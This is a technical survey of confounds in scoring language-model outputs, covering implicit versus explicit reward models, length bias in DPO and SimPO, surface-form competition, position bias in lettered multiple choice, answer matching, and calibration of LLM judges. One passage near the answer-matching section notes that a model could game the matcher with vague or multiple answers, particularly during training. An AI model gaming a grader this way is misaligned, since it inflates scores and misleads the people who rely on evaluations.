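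They also tested the idea on *Hamiltonian cycles*, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but generally hard to find. The researchers trained both kinds of reward from the same one-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid and one invalid route. On new networks, the implicit reward picked the valid route 99.3% of the time and the explicit model 98.0%. The implicit reward's own language model produced no valid routes when asked to write one for each network.

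The difficulty of writing good answers could still affect how well DPO trains a chatbot, but it can't be a general reason why an implicit reward would score answers less accurately.

### Learning from tokens or from meaning

Razin and colleagues' own explanation concerns what each kind of reward learns from a training pair. A language model turns a text into a *hidden representation*, a long vector of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. An explicit reward model computes its reward from the representation of the whole response, $h_{x,y}$, by taking the dot product with a learned vector $u$:

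$$R(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle.$$

To keep the mathematics manageable, they assume that training changes only the model's last layer. One training step on the pair $(y^+, y^-)$ then changes the explicit reward of some other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ by

$$\Delta R(\bar x, \bar y) = c\, \langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-} \rangle,$$

where $c$ is positive. The reward rises if the new response's representation lines up better with the preferred response than with the rejected one. The two responses don't need to share any words.

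For the implicit reward, the change depends on every pairing of a token in the new response with a token in a training response. If $a$ is the new token and $b$ the training token, and $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the model's next-token probabilities at their positions, the pairing has the weight

$$\rho = \mathbf{1}[a = b] - p_b(a) - p_a(b) + \sum_v p_a(v)\, p_b(v),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a=b]$ is 1 if the tokens match and 0 otherwise. The weight is positive for matching tokens. It is often negative for different tokens that could each take the other's place, which is exactly the situation with synonyms.

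Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "sure" 0.4, "no" 0.05 and "never" 0.01, and is trained on a pair in which people preferred "yes" to "no". For "sure", the weight is about −0.49 against "yes" and −0.04 against "no". The change in its reward is proportional to the difference, −0.45, so training on this pair lowers the reward for "sure" even though it means much the same as "yes". This is much like surface-form competition, except that it happens during training.

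The same calculation for "never" also gives −0.45. Training lowers both unseen words equally, so it gives no reason to rank "sure" above "never". Razin and colleagues generalize this for one-token responses, proving that an implicit reward ranks unseen tokens no better than chance however long training continues, while an explicit reward model can rank them correctly if their representations are suitably arranged.

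### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

Their experiments train all the layers, and the predicted weakness still appears. In a small test, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Preferred responses expressed agreement ("In my view, the answer is yes"), and rejected ones expressed disagreement ("My judgement: no"). Both kinds of reward ranked these responses perfectly. The researchers then substituted paraphrases, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". On new prompts, the explicit models still ranked 100% of the pairs correctly, but the implicit rewards ranked only 1.9% correctly.

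A score that far below 50% means that the implicit rewards were almost always higher for disagreement. The choice of paraphrases probably contributed. The agreeing paraphrases began with "My", as did half of the rejected responses in training, so a reward that follows tokens would tend to score them lower. This supports the explanation, but it also makes the result a poor guide to how much an ordinary paraphrase would reduce accuracy.

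In a larger test, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward from six instruction-tuned models of one to eight billion parameters, using 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat. They had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses and translate them into French and Spanish. They also tested the rewards on mathematics and code. The table shows average accuracy.

| Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
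|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The explicit models did better on every version of the chat data, but the paraphrases lowered the performance of both kinds of reward by six to seven points. Most of the gap was already there with the original wording. Razin and colleagues attribute this to the test responses, which resemble the training responses in meaning but use different words. Lin and colleagues found no such gap on held-out pairs. The small training set may be one reason for the difference, because a reward learned token by token benefits more from additional tokens.

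On new subjects, by contrast, the implicit rewards did far better than the explicit models on one mathematics test, about the same on the other, and better on code. After training on RewardMATH instead, the implicit rewards again did better on code (74.0% against 60.4%). But on RewardBench mathematics, where the subject was now familiar but the style was different, they scored 51.5% and the explicit models 98.8%. The token explanation accounts for the implicit rewards' losses on reworded responses but not for their advantage on code, which Razin and colleagues leave unexplained.

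### Whether the subtraction is to blame

Razin and colleagues also trained an implicit reward using only the trained model's log-probability, because subtracting the reference model's log-probability, which an explicit reward model doesn't do, might have caused the gap. With Llama 3.1 8B, the pattern stayed the same. It also stayed the same when they had an explicit model average the representations at every token instead of using only the last one. The weakness therefore seems to come from scoring a response by the probability of its own tokens, with or without a contrastive correction.

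Token probabilities can still work well as rewards when the token states a judgment of the response. The researchers trained the same six models to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a response was correct, and used the probability of "Yes" as the reward. After training on chat, these judges averaged 71.4% on the original test responses and 66.6% on the reworded and translated ones, compared with 64.6% and 60.2% for the implicit rewards. On new subjects they averaged 61.6%, well below the implicit rewards' 72.0%. The judges behaved like explicit reward models in both comparisons.

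### How length survives the subtraction

A long response has a low log-probability under both models, and subtracting one log-probability from the other removes much of that penalty. But the log-ratio is still a sum over tokens, so an average change per token adds up to more in a longer response. Suppose preference training raises the log-probability per token by an average of 0.02, perhaps because the model has adopted a tone that raters like. With $\beta = 0.1$, a 100-token response then has an implicit reward of 0.2, and a 400-token response in the same tone has 0.8. If training had lowered the average by 0.02, the rewards would be −0.2 and −0.8, and the shorter response would have the higher reward.

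Models trained with DPO tend to write at length. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two preference datasets. In the dialogue dataset, preferred responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7. Yet the DPO models wrote answers about twice as long on average, well outside the range of lengths in the data.

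Their remedy puts the length penalty into the original objective, replacing the reward $r(x,y)$ with $r(x,y) - \alpha |y|$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The same derivation then gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) + \alpha |y|,$$

and the loss gains the term $\alpha|y^+| - \alpha|y^-|$ inside the logistic function. Suppose $\alpha = 0.01$ and the preferred response is 100 tokens longer. The extra term is 1, so at the start of training the pair has a weight of 0.27 in the update instead of the usual 0.5. If the preferred response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which people chose the shorter answer.

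The log-ratio from such a model estimates the raters' reward minus the length penalty, so it suits grading when the evaluator considers length a confound. Adding $\alpha|y|$ back would give an estimate of the raters' reward, including any preference for length.

The penalty brought answer lengths much closer to those of the reference model. At the same $\beta$, it did not significantly change win rates as judged by GPT-4. Compared with ordinary DPO models that wrote answers of similar length, the penalized models had win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogue and nearly 15% higher on summaries. GPT-4 tends to favor long answers, so these figures may understate the benefit. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that another modification of DPO shortened answers by 10% to 40% while improving performance. Both studies measure what the trained model writes, which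 is only indirect evidence about how well its log-ratio grades other models' answers.

### Dropping the reference model

*SimPO* (2024) removes the reference model altogether. Its reward is the trained model's average log-probability per token,

$$r_{\rm SimPO}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi(y \mid x),$$

and its loss asks the preferred response to win by at least a margin $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big( r_{\rm SimPO}(x,y^+) - r_{\rm SimPO}(x,y^-) - \gamma \big).$$

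One motive for removing the reference model is to match training to use, since a chatbot generates text by choosing tokens that are probable under the trained model alone. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) explains that a model can satisfy the DPO loss while still giving the rejected response a higher probability. In the example of the detailed and stock replies, DPO's implicit reward is higher for the detailed reply. If both replies have 20 tokens, SimPO's reward is higher for the stock reply, which has an average log-probability of −1.5 per token, compared with −2.0 for the detailed reply. SimPO training would treat this ranking as an error and try to reverse it.

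*SimPO* reports better performance than earlier preference-training methods, without exploiting length. But its reward is the length-normalized log-likelihood under a preference-trained model, so when used for grading it can still favor common wording and long answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting a single bias, such as length, redirects the pressure of training toward other biases.

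### Results on a 2026 benchmark

*RMGAP* tests whether a judge adapts to what the user asked for. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses in different styles, and each response is the best choice for some prompts. For example, a request for a definition of armed robbery to use in legal documents calls for a terse, formal response, while a request for a talk to teenagers calls for a chatty one. A judge that ranked the four responses in the same order for every prompt would get 50% of pairs right and pick the best of four 25% of the time.

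| Judge | Pairs | Best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model, Tulu 3 8B | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Implicit reward, Tulu 3 8B | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Discounted likelihood score, Qwen2.5 7B | 61.3% | 37.2% |
| Probability of a "YES" verdict, Qwen2.5 7B | 66.8% | 43.8% |
| Explicit reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 70.0% | 49.2% |

The two Tulu judges share an underlying model, so they give the fairest comparison, and the explicit one scores 7.3 points higher on pairs. The implicit reward is only slightly better than a judge that ignores the prompt.

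The discounted likelihood score did better than the implicit reward, even though it involves no subtraction. It gives each token 7% less weight than the one before, so the 50th token counts for only about 3% as much as the first. This limits the influence of length. The implicit reward in this benchmark is a plain sum over responses that often run to hundreds of tokens, so length may explain some of its poor result. The two scores also come from different language models, and *RMGAP* did not test a discounted or length-normalized implicit reward, which would have helped separate the effect of length from that of the subtraction.

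## Changing the question instead of correcting the score

PMI and related corrections adjust the score without changing the prompt. Another approach changes the prompt, or what the model has to produce, so that the confound is less likely to affect the result. An evaluator can list the options in the prompt, so that the model sees the acceptable wordings, or compare a freely written answer with a reference. These changes remove some confounds but introduce others, and they can change which ability the test measures.

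### Measuring surface-form competition

Holtzman and colleagues inferred competition from gains in accuracy, which can have other causes. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues define it directly. For each option $\ell$ in the list $L$, let $G_\ell$ be the set of all strings that express the same idea, including $\ell$ itself. Surface-form competition (SFC) is the total probability that goes to the unlisted synonyms:

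$$\mathrm{SFC}(L, x) = \sum_{\ell \in L} \big( P(G_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x) \big).$$

A prediction free of competition would pick the option with the highest $P(G_\ell \mid x)$. Nobody can list every synonym, so the researchers look for a limit on the sum instead. They add up the probabilities of the listed options, which gives the *probability mass on the answer choices* (PMA):

$$\mathrm{PMA}(L, x) = \sum_{\ell \in L} P(\ell \mid x).$$

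If the options mean different things, their synonym sets don't overlap, and the total probability of those sets is at most one. Subtracting PMA then gives

$$0 \le \mathrm{SFC}(L, x) \le 1 - \mathrm{PMA}(L, x).$$

The bound also requires that no option be the beginning of another (as "2" is of "200"), because the probabilities of two such options would overlap. At most 24 of the 1,140 MMLU questions in the study broke this rule.

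The leftover probability also shows when competition cannot have changed the prediction. Let $\hat y$ be the highest-scoring option and $y_2$ the runner-up. Even if all the probability outside the list belonged to synonyms of the runner-up, $\hat y$ would still win whenever

$$1 - \mathrm{PMA}(L, x) < P(\hat y \mid x) - P(y_2 \mid x).$$

In an example from Wiegreffe and colleagues, "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. PMA is 0.90, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Giving all of that to "puddle" would raise it only to 0.45, so the prediction would still be "whirlpool bath".

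The condition can rule out competition, but it can't show that competition occurred. In the earlier cloze example, "coffee cup" had probability 0.010 and "whirlpool bath" had 0.0072. If these are the only options, PMA is about 0.017, and the remaining 0.983 is far larger than the gap of 0.0028 between them. Competition could have decided the result, but most of the remaining probability might belong to strings unrelated to either option.

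### What listing the options does

In early 2023, Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on questions from MMLU, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. Three were base models (OPT 30B and the curie and davinci sizes of GPT-3), and three had been tuned further (davinci-instruct-beta, FLAN-T5 XXL and text-davinci-003). They used the cloze format, the lettered format, and a third format in which the prompt lists the options and the full text of each option is scored. All six models are now several generations old, so the accuracy figures are mostly of historical interest.

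The table gives results on MMLU with one worked example in the prompt. Chance is 25%.

| Model | PMA, cloze | PMA, lettered | Accuracy, cloze | Accuracy, cloze with PMI | Accuracy, lettered | Accuracy, lettered with PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 2.5% | 97.9% | 33.9% | 34.7% | 27.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-3 curie | 2.6% | 98.5% | 34.2% | 36.9% | 26.4% | 29.7% |
| GPT-3 davinci | 4.4% | 98.7% | 38.5% | 41.8% | 41.2% | 28.8% |
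| davinci-instruct-beta | 3.4% | 97.6% | 38.1% | 42.1% | 40.1% | 30.1% |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 3.4% | 99.4% | 34.2% | 39.9% | 54.3% | 38.3% |
| text-davinci-003 | 4.9% | 99.9% | 47.5% | 51.9% | 65.3% | 52.9% |

Listing the options with letters raised PMA to nearly 100% for every model. Depending on the model, competition could not have changed the prediction on 78% to 100% of the lettered questions, compared with less than 4% of the cloze questions. But the accuracy of OPT 30B and curie fell almost to chance. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options, OPT 30B dropped from 57.4% in the cloze format to 18.4% in the lettered one.

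A further test without worked examples helps explain how PMA and accuracy can diverge. Adding only the options to a nearly empty prompt raised average PMA on MMLU from 0% to 67%. Adding the question raised PMA by just 3 points but accuracy by 12. So PMA mostly reflects whether the model keeps to the listed wordings, which it can do without identifying the correct one. In the lettered format, a high PMA is almost automatic because a letter is the only sensible way to continue the prompt.

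The effect of PMI depended on whether the options were visible. In the cloze format, it raised accuracy in 88 of the 90 combinations of model, dataset and number of worked examples. The two exceptions were drops of 0.2 and 1.4 points for OPT 30B on CommonsenseQA. In the lettered format, PMI generally hurt the strongest tuned models. In the table, it lowered accuracy by 12 points for text-davinci-003 and 16 points for FLAN-T5, although it made little difference to text-davinci-003 on OpenBookQA.

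The choice of baseline may have contributed to these losses. Wiegreffe and colleagues measured the prior after only the last line of the prompt, such as "Answer:", with no options or worked examples. That baseline misses any letter preference that appears only when the options are present. But this can't fully explain the losses, because a version that kept the options in the baseline did even worse.

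They recommend the cloze format with a correction such as PMI for base models, and the lettered format without correction for instruction-tuned ones. The advice for tuned models fits only two of the three they tested. The third, davinci-instruct-beta, did best on all three datasets in the cloze format with PMI, which is what they recommend for base models. I suspect that a model's skill with lettered questions matters more than whether it has been instruction-tuned. FLAN-T5's results should also be discounted somewhat because its training included both CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA.

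The study had no pair of base and tuned models known to be directly comparable. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) later made that comparison on problems involving numbers and found that, with few exceptions, chat versions put more probability on the relevant tokens than their base versions did. This supports a link between tuning and PMA but leaves the link to accuracy open.

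Later practice for base models partly follows the advice. *OLMES* specifies PMI for cloze scoring on ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA because the answer options in these benchmarks often contain unexpected wordings. Qian and colleagues found the cloze format preferable for small models and the lettered format increasingly competitive for larger ones.

### Biases that come with the letters

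The lettered format largely removes competition between wordings, but a model may prefer certain letters or positions. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this preference by making A the correct answer to every MMLU question, then B, then C, then D. A model that responded only to content would score the same each time. The table gives the difference between the scores for the best and worst positions, in percentage points.

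| Model | Direct answer | Direct, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less position bias, but the trend is uneven. Qwen3 235B had a bigger gap than Qwen3 8B when answering directly. Asking the model to reason step by step reduced the bias more consistently than increasing model size did, and models trained to reason at length before answering had almost no bias. Worked examples sometimes made the bias much worse, as with the smallest Qwen3 model. The bias is also larger outside English, and GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese even when it reasoned step by step.

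These figures come from written answers. When an evaluator instead reads the probability of a letter immediately after the question, the model hasn't written any reasoning that could help.

Simply deleting the letters lowers scores. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports a loss of 2.1 points on MMLU and 7.0 on CommonsenseQA, because the evaluator then has to score the options by cloze likelihood. Deleting the letters may also increase bias toward the first option. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), models writing multiple-choice questions put the correct answer first more often when the options had no labels. This is only a hint, because writing questions is a different task from answering them.

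### Replacing the letters with dashes

Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, keep the list of options but put the same dash in front of each one. Their method also avoids likelihood scoring:

1. The prompt asks the model to reason and then repeat its chosen option in full.
2. A set of text-matching rules extracts the final answer.
3. An embedding model, which turns texts into vectors that lie close together when the meanings are similar, compares the answer with every option. The closest option counts as the model's choice.

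Without distinct labels, a model can't favor an answer because it is labeled "A". Length and word frequency no longer affect the result through a likelihood score, and the method works with commercial models that don't provide token probabilities. In one test, it added about 3% to the running time.

To expose biases, Nowak and colleagues built NonsenseQA, a set of 1,000 questions made of random words. Each has four random options, one marked correct at random, so accuracy should be about 25% in an unbiased test. They moved the correct answer to a fixed position in both the test questions and the five worked examples. Across the 13 models and all the arrangements, accuracy averaged 66.8% when the options were labelled with letters and 34.7% when they were labelled with dashes. Accuracy for gpt-oss-20b fell from 95.4% to 54.0%, still more than twice chance. Having the model write out the full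 option reduced the bias more than replacing the letters did.

A high score on NonsenseQA shows that a model can pick up a pattern from the examples. Following that pattern is the only way to beat guessing when a question has no meaning, so the score doesn't establish that the model would also follow it on a question it could answer. Real benchmarks give better evidence of that. The table shows accuracy averaged over the 13 models, first with the options in their original order and then over all arrangements of the options.

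| Benchmark | Letters, original order | Dashes, original order | Letters, all arrangements | Dashes, all arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 73.5% | 74.0% | 79.3% | 74.7% |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 55.4% | 52.9% | 49.7% | 46.0% |

On CommonsenseQA, the two formats were about equally accurate in the original order. Including the arrangements with a fixed answer position raised the lettered average by almost six points and the dashed average by less than one. The lettered format's advantage across all arrangements therefore probably came from the giveaway in the worked examples and reflected little real knowledge.

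On MMLU-Pro, however, moving the correct answer lowered accuracy in both formats, so a strong position bias remained after the labels changed. Nowak and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not meant to remove position bias. Across five benchmarks, it cut the variance in accuracy between arrangements to about a third of its value with letters, but on MMLU-Pro it left the variance almost unchanged, at a ratio of 0.99. Average accuracy on MMLU-Pro also changed considerably for individual models, falling from 54.8% to 42.8% for gpt-oss-20b and rising from 49.2% to 55.6% for Gemma 3 12B.

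The matching step is a new source of error. Two options that differ by one digit or a "not" may have very similar vectors, and matching could then select the wrong one. Changing the embedding model made little difference on CommonsenseQA, the only benchmark where this was tested, but the options there are mostly short and distinct. Matching errors might therefore explain some of the losses on MMLU-Pro.

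### Comparing a written answer with a reference

Any list of options, whether marked with letters or dashes, can help a model that doesn't know the answer, because the right option sometimes stands out even without the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) remove the list. The model sees only the question and writes an answer in its own words. A second model, the *matcher*, then receives the question, this answer and a reference answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing.

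Answer matching removes position and letter biases because there are no options to order or label. It also deals directly with surface-form competition by accepting any wording of the right idea. The matcher only has to recognize a paraphrase of the reference answer, which is easier than judging whether an answer is true without a reference.

Chandak and colleagues first tested the method on difficult problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark where a program can check written answers. They graded Qwen2.5 7B in several ways and compared each grade with the program's grade for the model's written answer. They measured agreement with Scott's $\pi$, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

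| Grading method | Agreement with the program |
|---|---|
| Answer matching, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching, Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| Judge without a reference, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.72 |
| Model checks each option separately | 0.43 |
| Lettered format | 0.26 |
| Cloze format | 0.07 |

A 1.7-billion-parameter matcher did far better than a 671-billion-parameter judge that had no reference answer. About 85% of the lettered format's errors gave the model credit for a problem it got wrong when it had to write the answer. Checking each option separately produced about the same overall accuracy as answer matching (roughly 50% and 52%), but the two methods often differed on which problems the model had solved, so an accurate average can still include many wrong grades.

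The comparison favors answer matching by design, because the matcher and the program grade the same written answer, while the lettered and cloze formats test the model in a different way. Their low agreement with the program shows that choosing an option is a poor substitute for writing an answer, which is the ability that matters for a chatbot, but the formats may still measure choosing well. The cloze format also gave the model no chance to reason first, and the researchers scored it by raw likelihood, so the 0.07 doesn't show how well PMI would have done.

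Answers in ordinary language are a harder test for a matcher because no program can check them. Two of the researchers graded about 800 responses on each of two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions). They compared each response with the reference answer and could use web searches and calculators. Recent large matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and small Qwen3 models came close. Strong judges without a reference answer did worse, and more than 80% of their errors came from accepting wrong answers.

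The change of method also moved several open-weight models down the rankings and some commercial chat models up. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond dropped by more than 20% across models, so they had more room to improve on the test than the lettered scores suggested. The total cost was no higher than for lettered questions, even with DeepSeek-V3 as the matcher, because models wrote longer responses when they had options to work through.

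Answer matching needs questions that make sense without their options and have only one right answer. On the bath question from CommonsenseQA, a strict matcher could reject "a bathtub", a good answer, because the reference is "whirlpool bath", which would again penalize wording. To avoid such cases, Chandak and colleagues kept 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 from GPQA-Diamond for their comparison with human grades. They report that this kind of filtering removed more than half the questions and shifted the balance toward science and mathematics, so the near-human agreement applies to the questions that remained.

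A model could also exploit the matcher by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. The researchers did not test this, but they suggest reporting multiple-choice results alongside the matcher's, so that a high score under the matcher but not on multiple choice would raise suspicion. The risk is probably greater in training, where a model can learn over many attempts which answers the matcher accepts.

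A reference is of little use for some tasks. If a question asks for a network with a certain property, many networks may be correct, and checking the property can be much easier than comparing the answer with a reference. Translations and summaries have too many good versions for one reference to cover, so grading them usually requires a judge that can assess quality directly.

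## Corrections for models that grade free text

Summaries, translations and chatbot replies don't come with a fixed list of answers to score, as multiple-choice questions do, so a judge has to grade whatever text it receives. An evaluator can use the likelihood of the text or have the judge produce a grade, such as 4 out of 5. Both kinds of score have confounds, and researchers have tried to correct them by subtraction.

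### Likelihood as a measure of quality

The early metrics applied cloze scoring to whole texts. Yuan and Neubig (2021), in *BARTScore*, treated evaluation as a text-generation problem. If a model has learned to turn a source or reference text into the text being graded, it should give a better text a higher probability. *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) writes the score for a text $y$ of $N$ tokens, given a reference $r$, as

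$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, r).$$

This metric is a length-normalized likelihood score, so it can favor common wording. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) describes a later metric, GPTScore, which used generative models to grade several aspects of quality. Both metrics are now mainly of historical interest, because evaluators more often prompt a judge model for a grade or a verdict.

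### Written grades still favor probable text

A judge model's written grade can be related to the likelihood of the text it grades, even though the grade doesn't include that likelihood. Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, define *likelihood bias* as a judge's tendency to overrate probable texts and underrate improbable ones, compared with human raters. They rescale the judge's grades and the human ratings to the same mean and range, then subtract the human rating from the judge's grade. The bias score is the Spearman correlation between this difference and the text's log-probability, a measure of how similarly the two rank the texts. A score of 0 means no bias and 1 means the maximum bias.

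Researchers tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B as judges of sentences written from structured data and corrections of ungrammatical sentences. Each prompt initially contained eight randomly chosen graded examples. To reduce likelihood bias, they replaced these with the eight examples on which the judge had been most biased, each shown with its human rating.

| Task | Judge | Bias, random examples | Bias, chosen examples | Correlation with humans, random | Correlation with humans, chosen |
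|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from data | GPT-3.5 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Sentences from data | Llama 2 13B | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Grammar correction | GPT-3.5 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Grammar correction | Llama 2 13B | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The chosen examples reduced bias and improved agreement with human raters in all four cases, although neither overall change was statistically significant for grammar correction. When grading sentences generated from data, GPT-3.5 was more biased on relevance (0.43) than on fluency (0.26). This makes sense because fluent text tends to be probable.

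The bias scores for the two judges are hard to compare because Ohi and colleagues used Llama's likelihoods for both, as OpenAI did not provide them for GPT-3.5. The measure can also hide bias in a poor judge. A judge that graded at random would underrate the texts that people rate highly, and if those texts were also the more probable ones, its bias score would be negative.

Likelihood bias might also explain *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to overrate its own writing. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested eight models on Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 dialogues in which people compared responses from two models. GPT-4 agreed with the human choice on 94.5% of pairs where people preferred GPT-4's response, but on only 42.5% of pairs where they preferred the other response. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest for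 any of the eight models, though the 42.5% comes from only 278 pairs.

Wataoka and colleagues examined *perplexity*, which is low when a text is predictable to a model. Four of the six open models favored low-perplexity responses more strongly than people did. For most of the six, this preference was about as strong when the judge had written neither response. Every model also assigned lower perplexity to its own responses on average, so the researchers conclude that self-preference is largely a preference for familiar text.

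That conclusion fits some of the models better than others. One of the four, oasst-pythia-12b, slightly underrated its own responses, so familiarity can't be the only influence. Perplexities were also unavailable for GPT-4, the model with the most self-preference. Newer Llama 2 and Llama 3 models did favor low-perplexity text more than people did, but the dataset had no human ratings of these models' own responses. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), a follow-up on open-ended tasks, tried to reduce self-preference by changing response style and post-training data, rather than by subtracting a baseline.

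### Asking the judge for a random number

A judge that grades from 1 to 5 may favor certain numbers regardless of the text. Contextual calibration would measure this habit on an input such as "N/A". Asato and colleagues instead ask the judge for a random number, a request to which an unbiased model should give every grade equal probability. Their method has three steps:

1. Ask for a random integer within the grading scale, using ten different wordings of the request, and average the probability of each number. In one version, the grading instructions come before the request.
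2. When the judge grades a real text, divide the probability of each grade by its average from step 1, raised to the power $\lambda$.
3. Rescale the results to sum to one, and use the probability-weighted average of the grades as the final score.

For a text $x$ and a grade $g$, the corrected probability is

$$\tilde P(g \mid x) \propto \frac{P(g \mid x)}{P_{\rm random}(g)^{\lambda}}.$$

On the log scale, this correction subtracts $\lambda \log P_{\rm random}(g)$, so the counter-hypothesis is the same judge with no text to grade. Suppose a judge gives a summary a 4 with probability 0.5 and a 3 with probability 0.4, and picks 4 four times as often as 3 when asked for a random number. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the correction lowers the odds of a 4 against a 3 from 1.25 to 0.63.

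The researchers tested five instruction-tuned judges of 7 to 14 billion parameters and chose $\lambda$ using texts with human ratings. The table shows the average Spearman correlation with those ratings.

| What the judge graded | Raw | Contextual calibration | Random number | Random number after grading instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of chatbot replies | 0.130 | 0.156 | 0.144 | 0.138 |
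| Coherence of summaries | 0.344 | 0.368 | 0.350 | 0.380 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.619 | 0.681 | 0.650 | 0.715 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | 0.563 | 0.628 | 0.581 | 0.617 |

Including the grading instructions helped on three of the four tasks, which suggests that a judge's bias toward certain numbers depends partly on the task. The advantage of using random numbers over contextual calibration is less certain. On sentence similarity, much of that advantage comes from Llama 3.1 8B, whose correlation rose from 0.075 to 0.470 with random numbers and to 0.315 with contextual calibration. Without Llama, the average correlation is 0.776 with random numbers and 0.773 with contextual calibration.

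The results on helpfulness show how the random-number baseline can fail. Human raters most often gave the top grade, 4, while four of the five judges gave most replies a 3. The judges favored 3 only when they had a reply to grade, not when asked for a random number, so the correction made 3 even more likely. No adjustment to $\lambda$ could have removed this bias.

Choosing $\lambda$ is also difficult. Asato and colleagues first searched between 0.1 and 1. When they extended the search to 10, the average correlation for summaries fell from 0.380 to 0.314, because the values that worked best on the tuning texts worked less well on the test texts.

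### Subtracting the grades of a related model

Another way to measure a judge model's bias toward certain scores is to use a smaller model with similar biases. In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fujinuma (2025) found that changing a five-point scale from 1–5 to 2–6 can greatly change how well a judge's grades match human ratings. On the 2–6 scale, for example, both Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B gave far too many summaries a 4.

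The correction takes the log-probability of each possible grade from the main judge and from a smaller *assistant* of the same family, both reading the same summary. The corrected score for grade $g$ is

$$\log P_{\rm main}(g \mid x) - \lambda \log P_{\rm assistant}(g \mid x),$$

and the judge outputs the highest-scoring grade. A temperature setting makes the assistant's probabilities more or less even before the subtraction. Fujinuma chose $\lambda$ and the temperature separately for each scale, using a tenth of the articles in SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries with human ratings.

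The table shows Spearman correlations with human ratings of coherence.

| Scale | Qwen2.5 14B | With 3B assistant | Llama 3.1 8B | With 1B assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.452 | 0.458 | 0.384 | 0.363 |
| 1–5 | 0.468 | 0.470 | 0.309 | 0.390 |
| 2–6 | 0.313 | 0.426 | 0.257 | 0.337 |
| 3–7 | 0.336 | 0.398 | 0.426 | 0.408 |
| Average | 0.392 | 0.438 | 0.344 | 0.375 |

Qwen's average rose by 11.7% in relative terms, but nearly all of the gain came from the two unusual scales. The correction made almost no difference on the standard 1–5 scale, so an evaluator using Qwen could do just as well by keeping to that scale. Llama's best result, 0.426, came on the 3–7 scale without the correction. The correction is therefore most useful to someone who has to use a particular scale and can't test which one suits the judge.

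The Qwen assistant was nearly useless as a judge. About 98% of its written outputs contained no readable grade, and its grades had almost no correlation with human ratings. But its probabilities on the 0–4 scale peaked at 2, as the 7B model's did. A poor judge can therefore be a good baseline, because subtracting its scores removes a shared bias but very little information about quality. When Fujinuma used the more capable 7B model as the assistant, the 14B model's correlation on the 1–5 scale fell from 0.470 to 0.282. Fujinuma suggests that a larger assistant is more likely to penalize grades that the main model got right.

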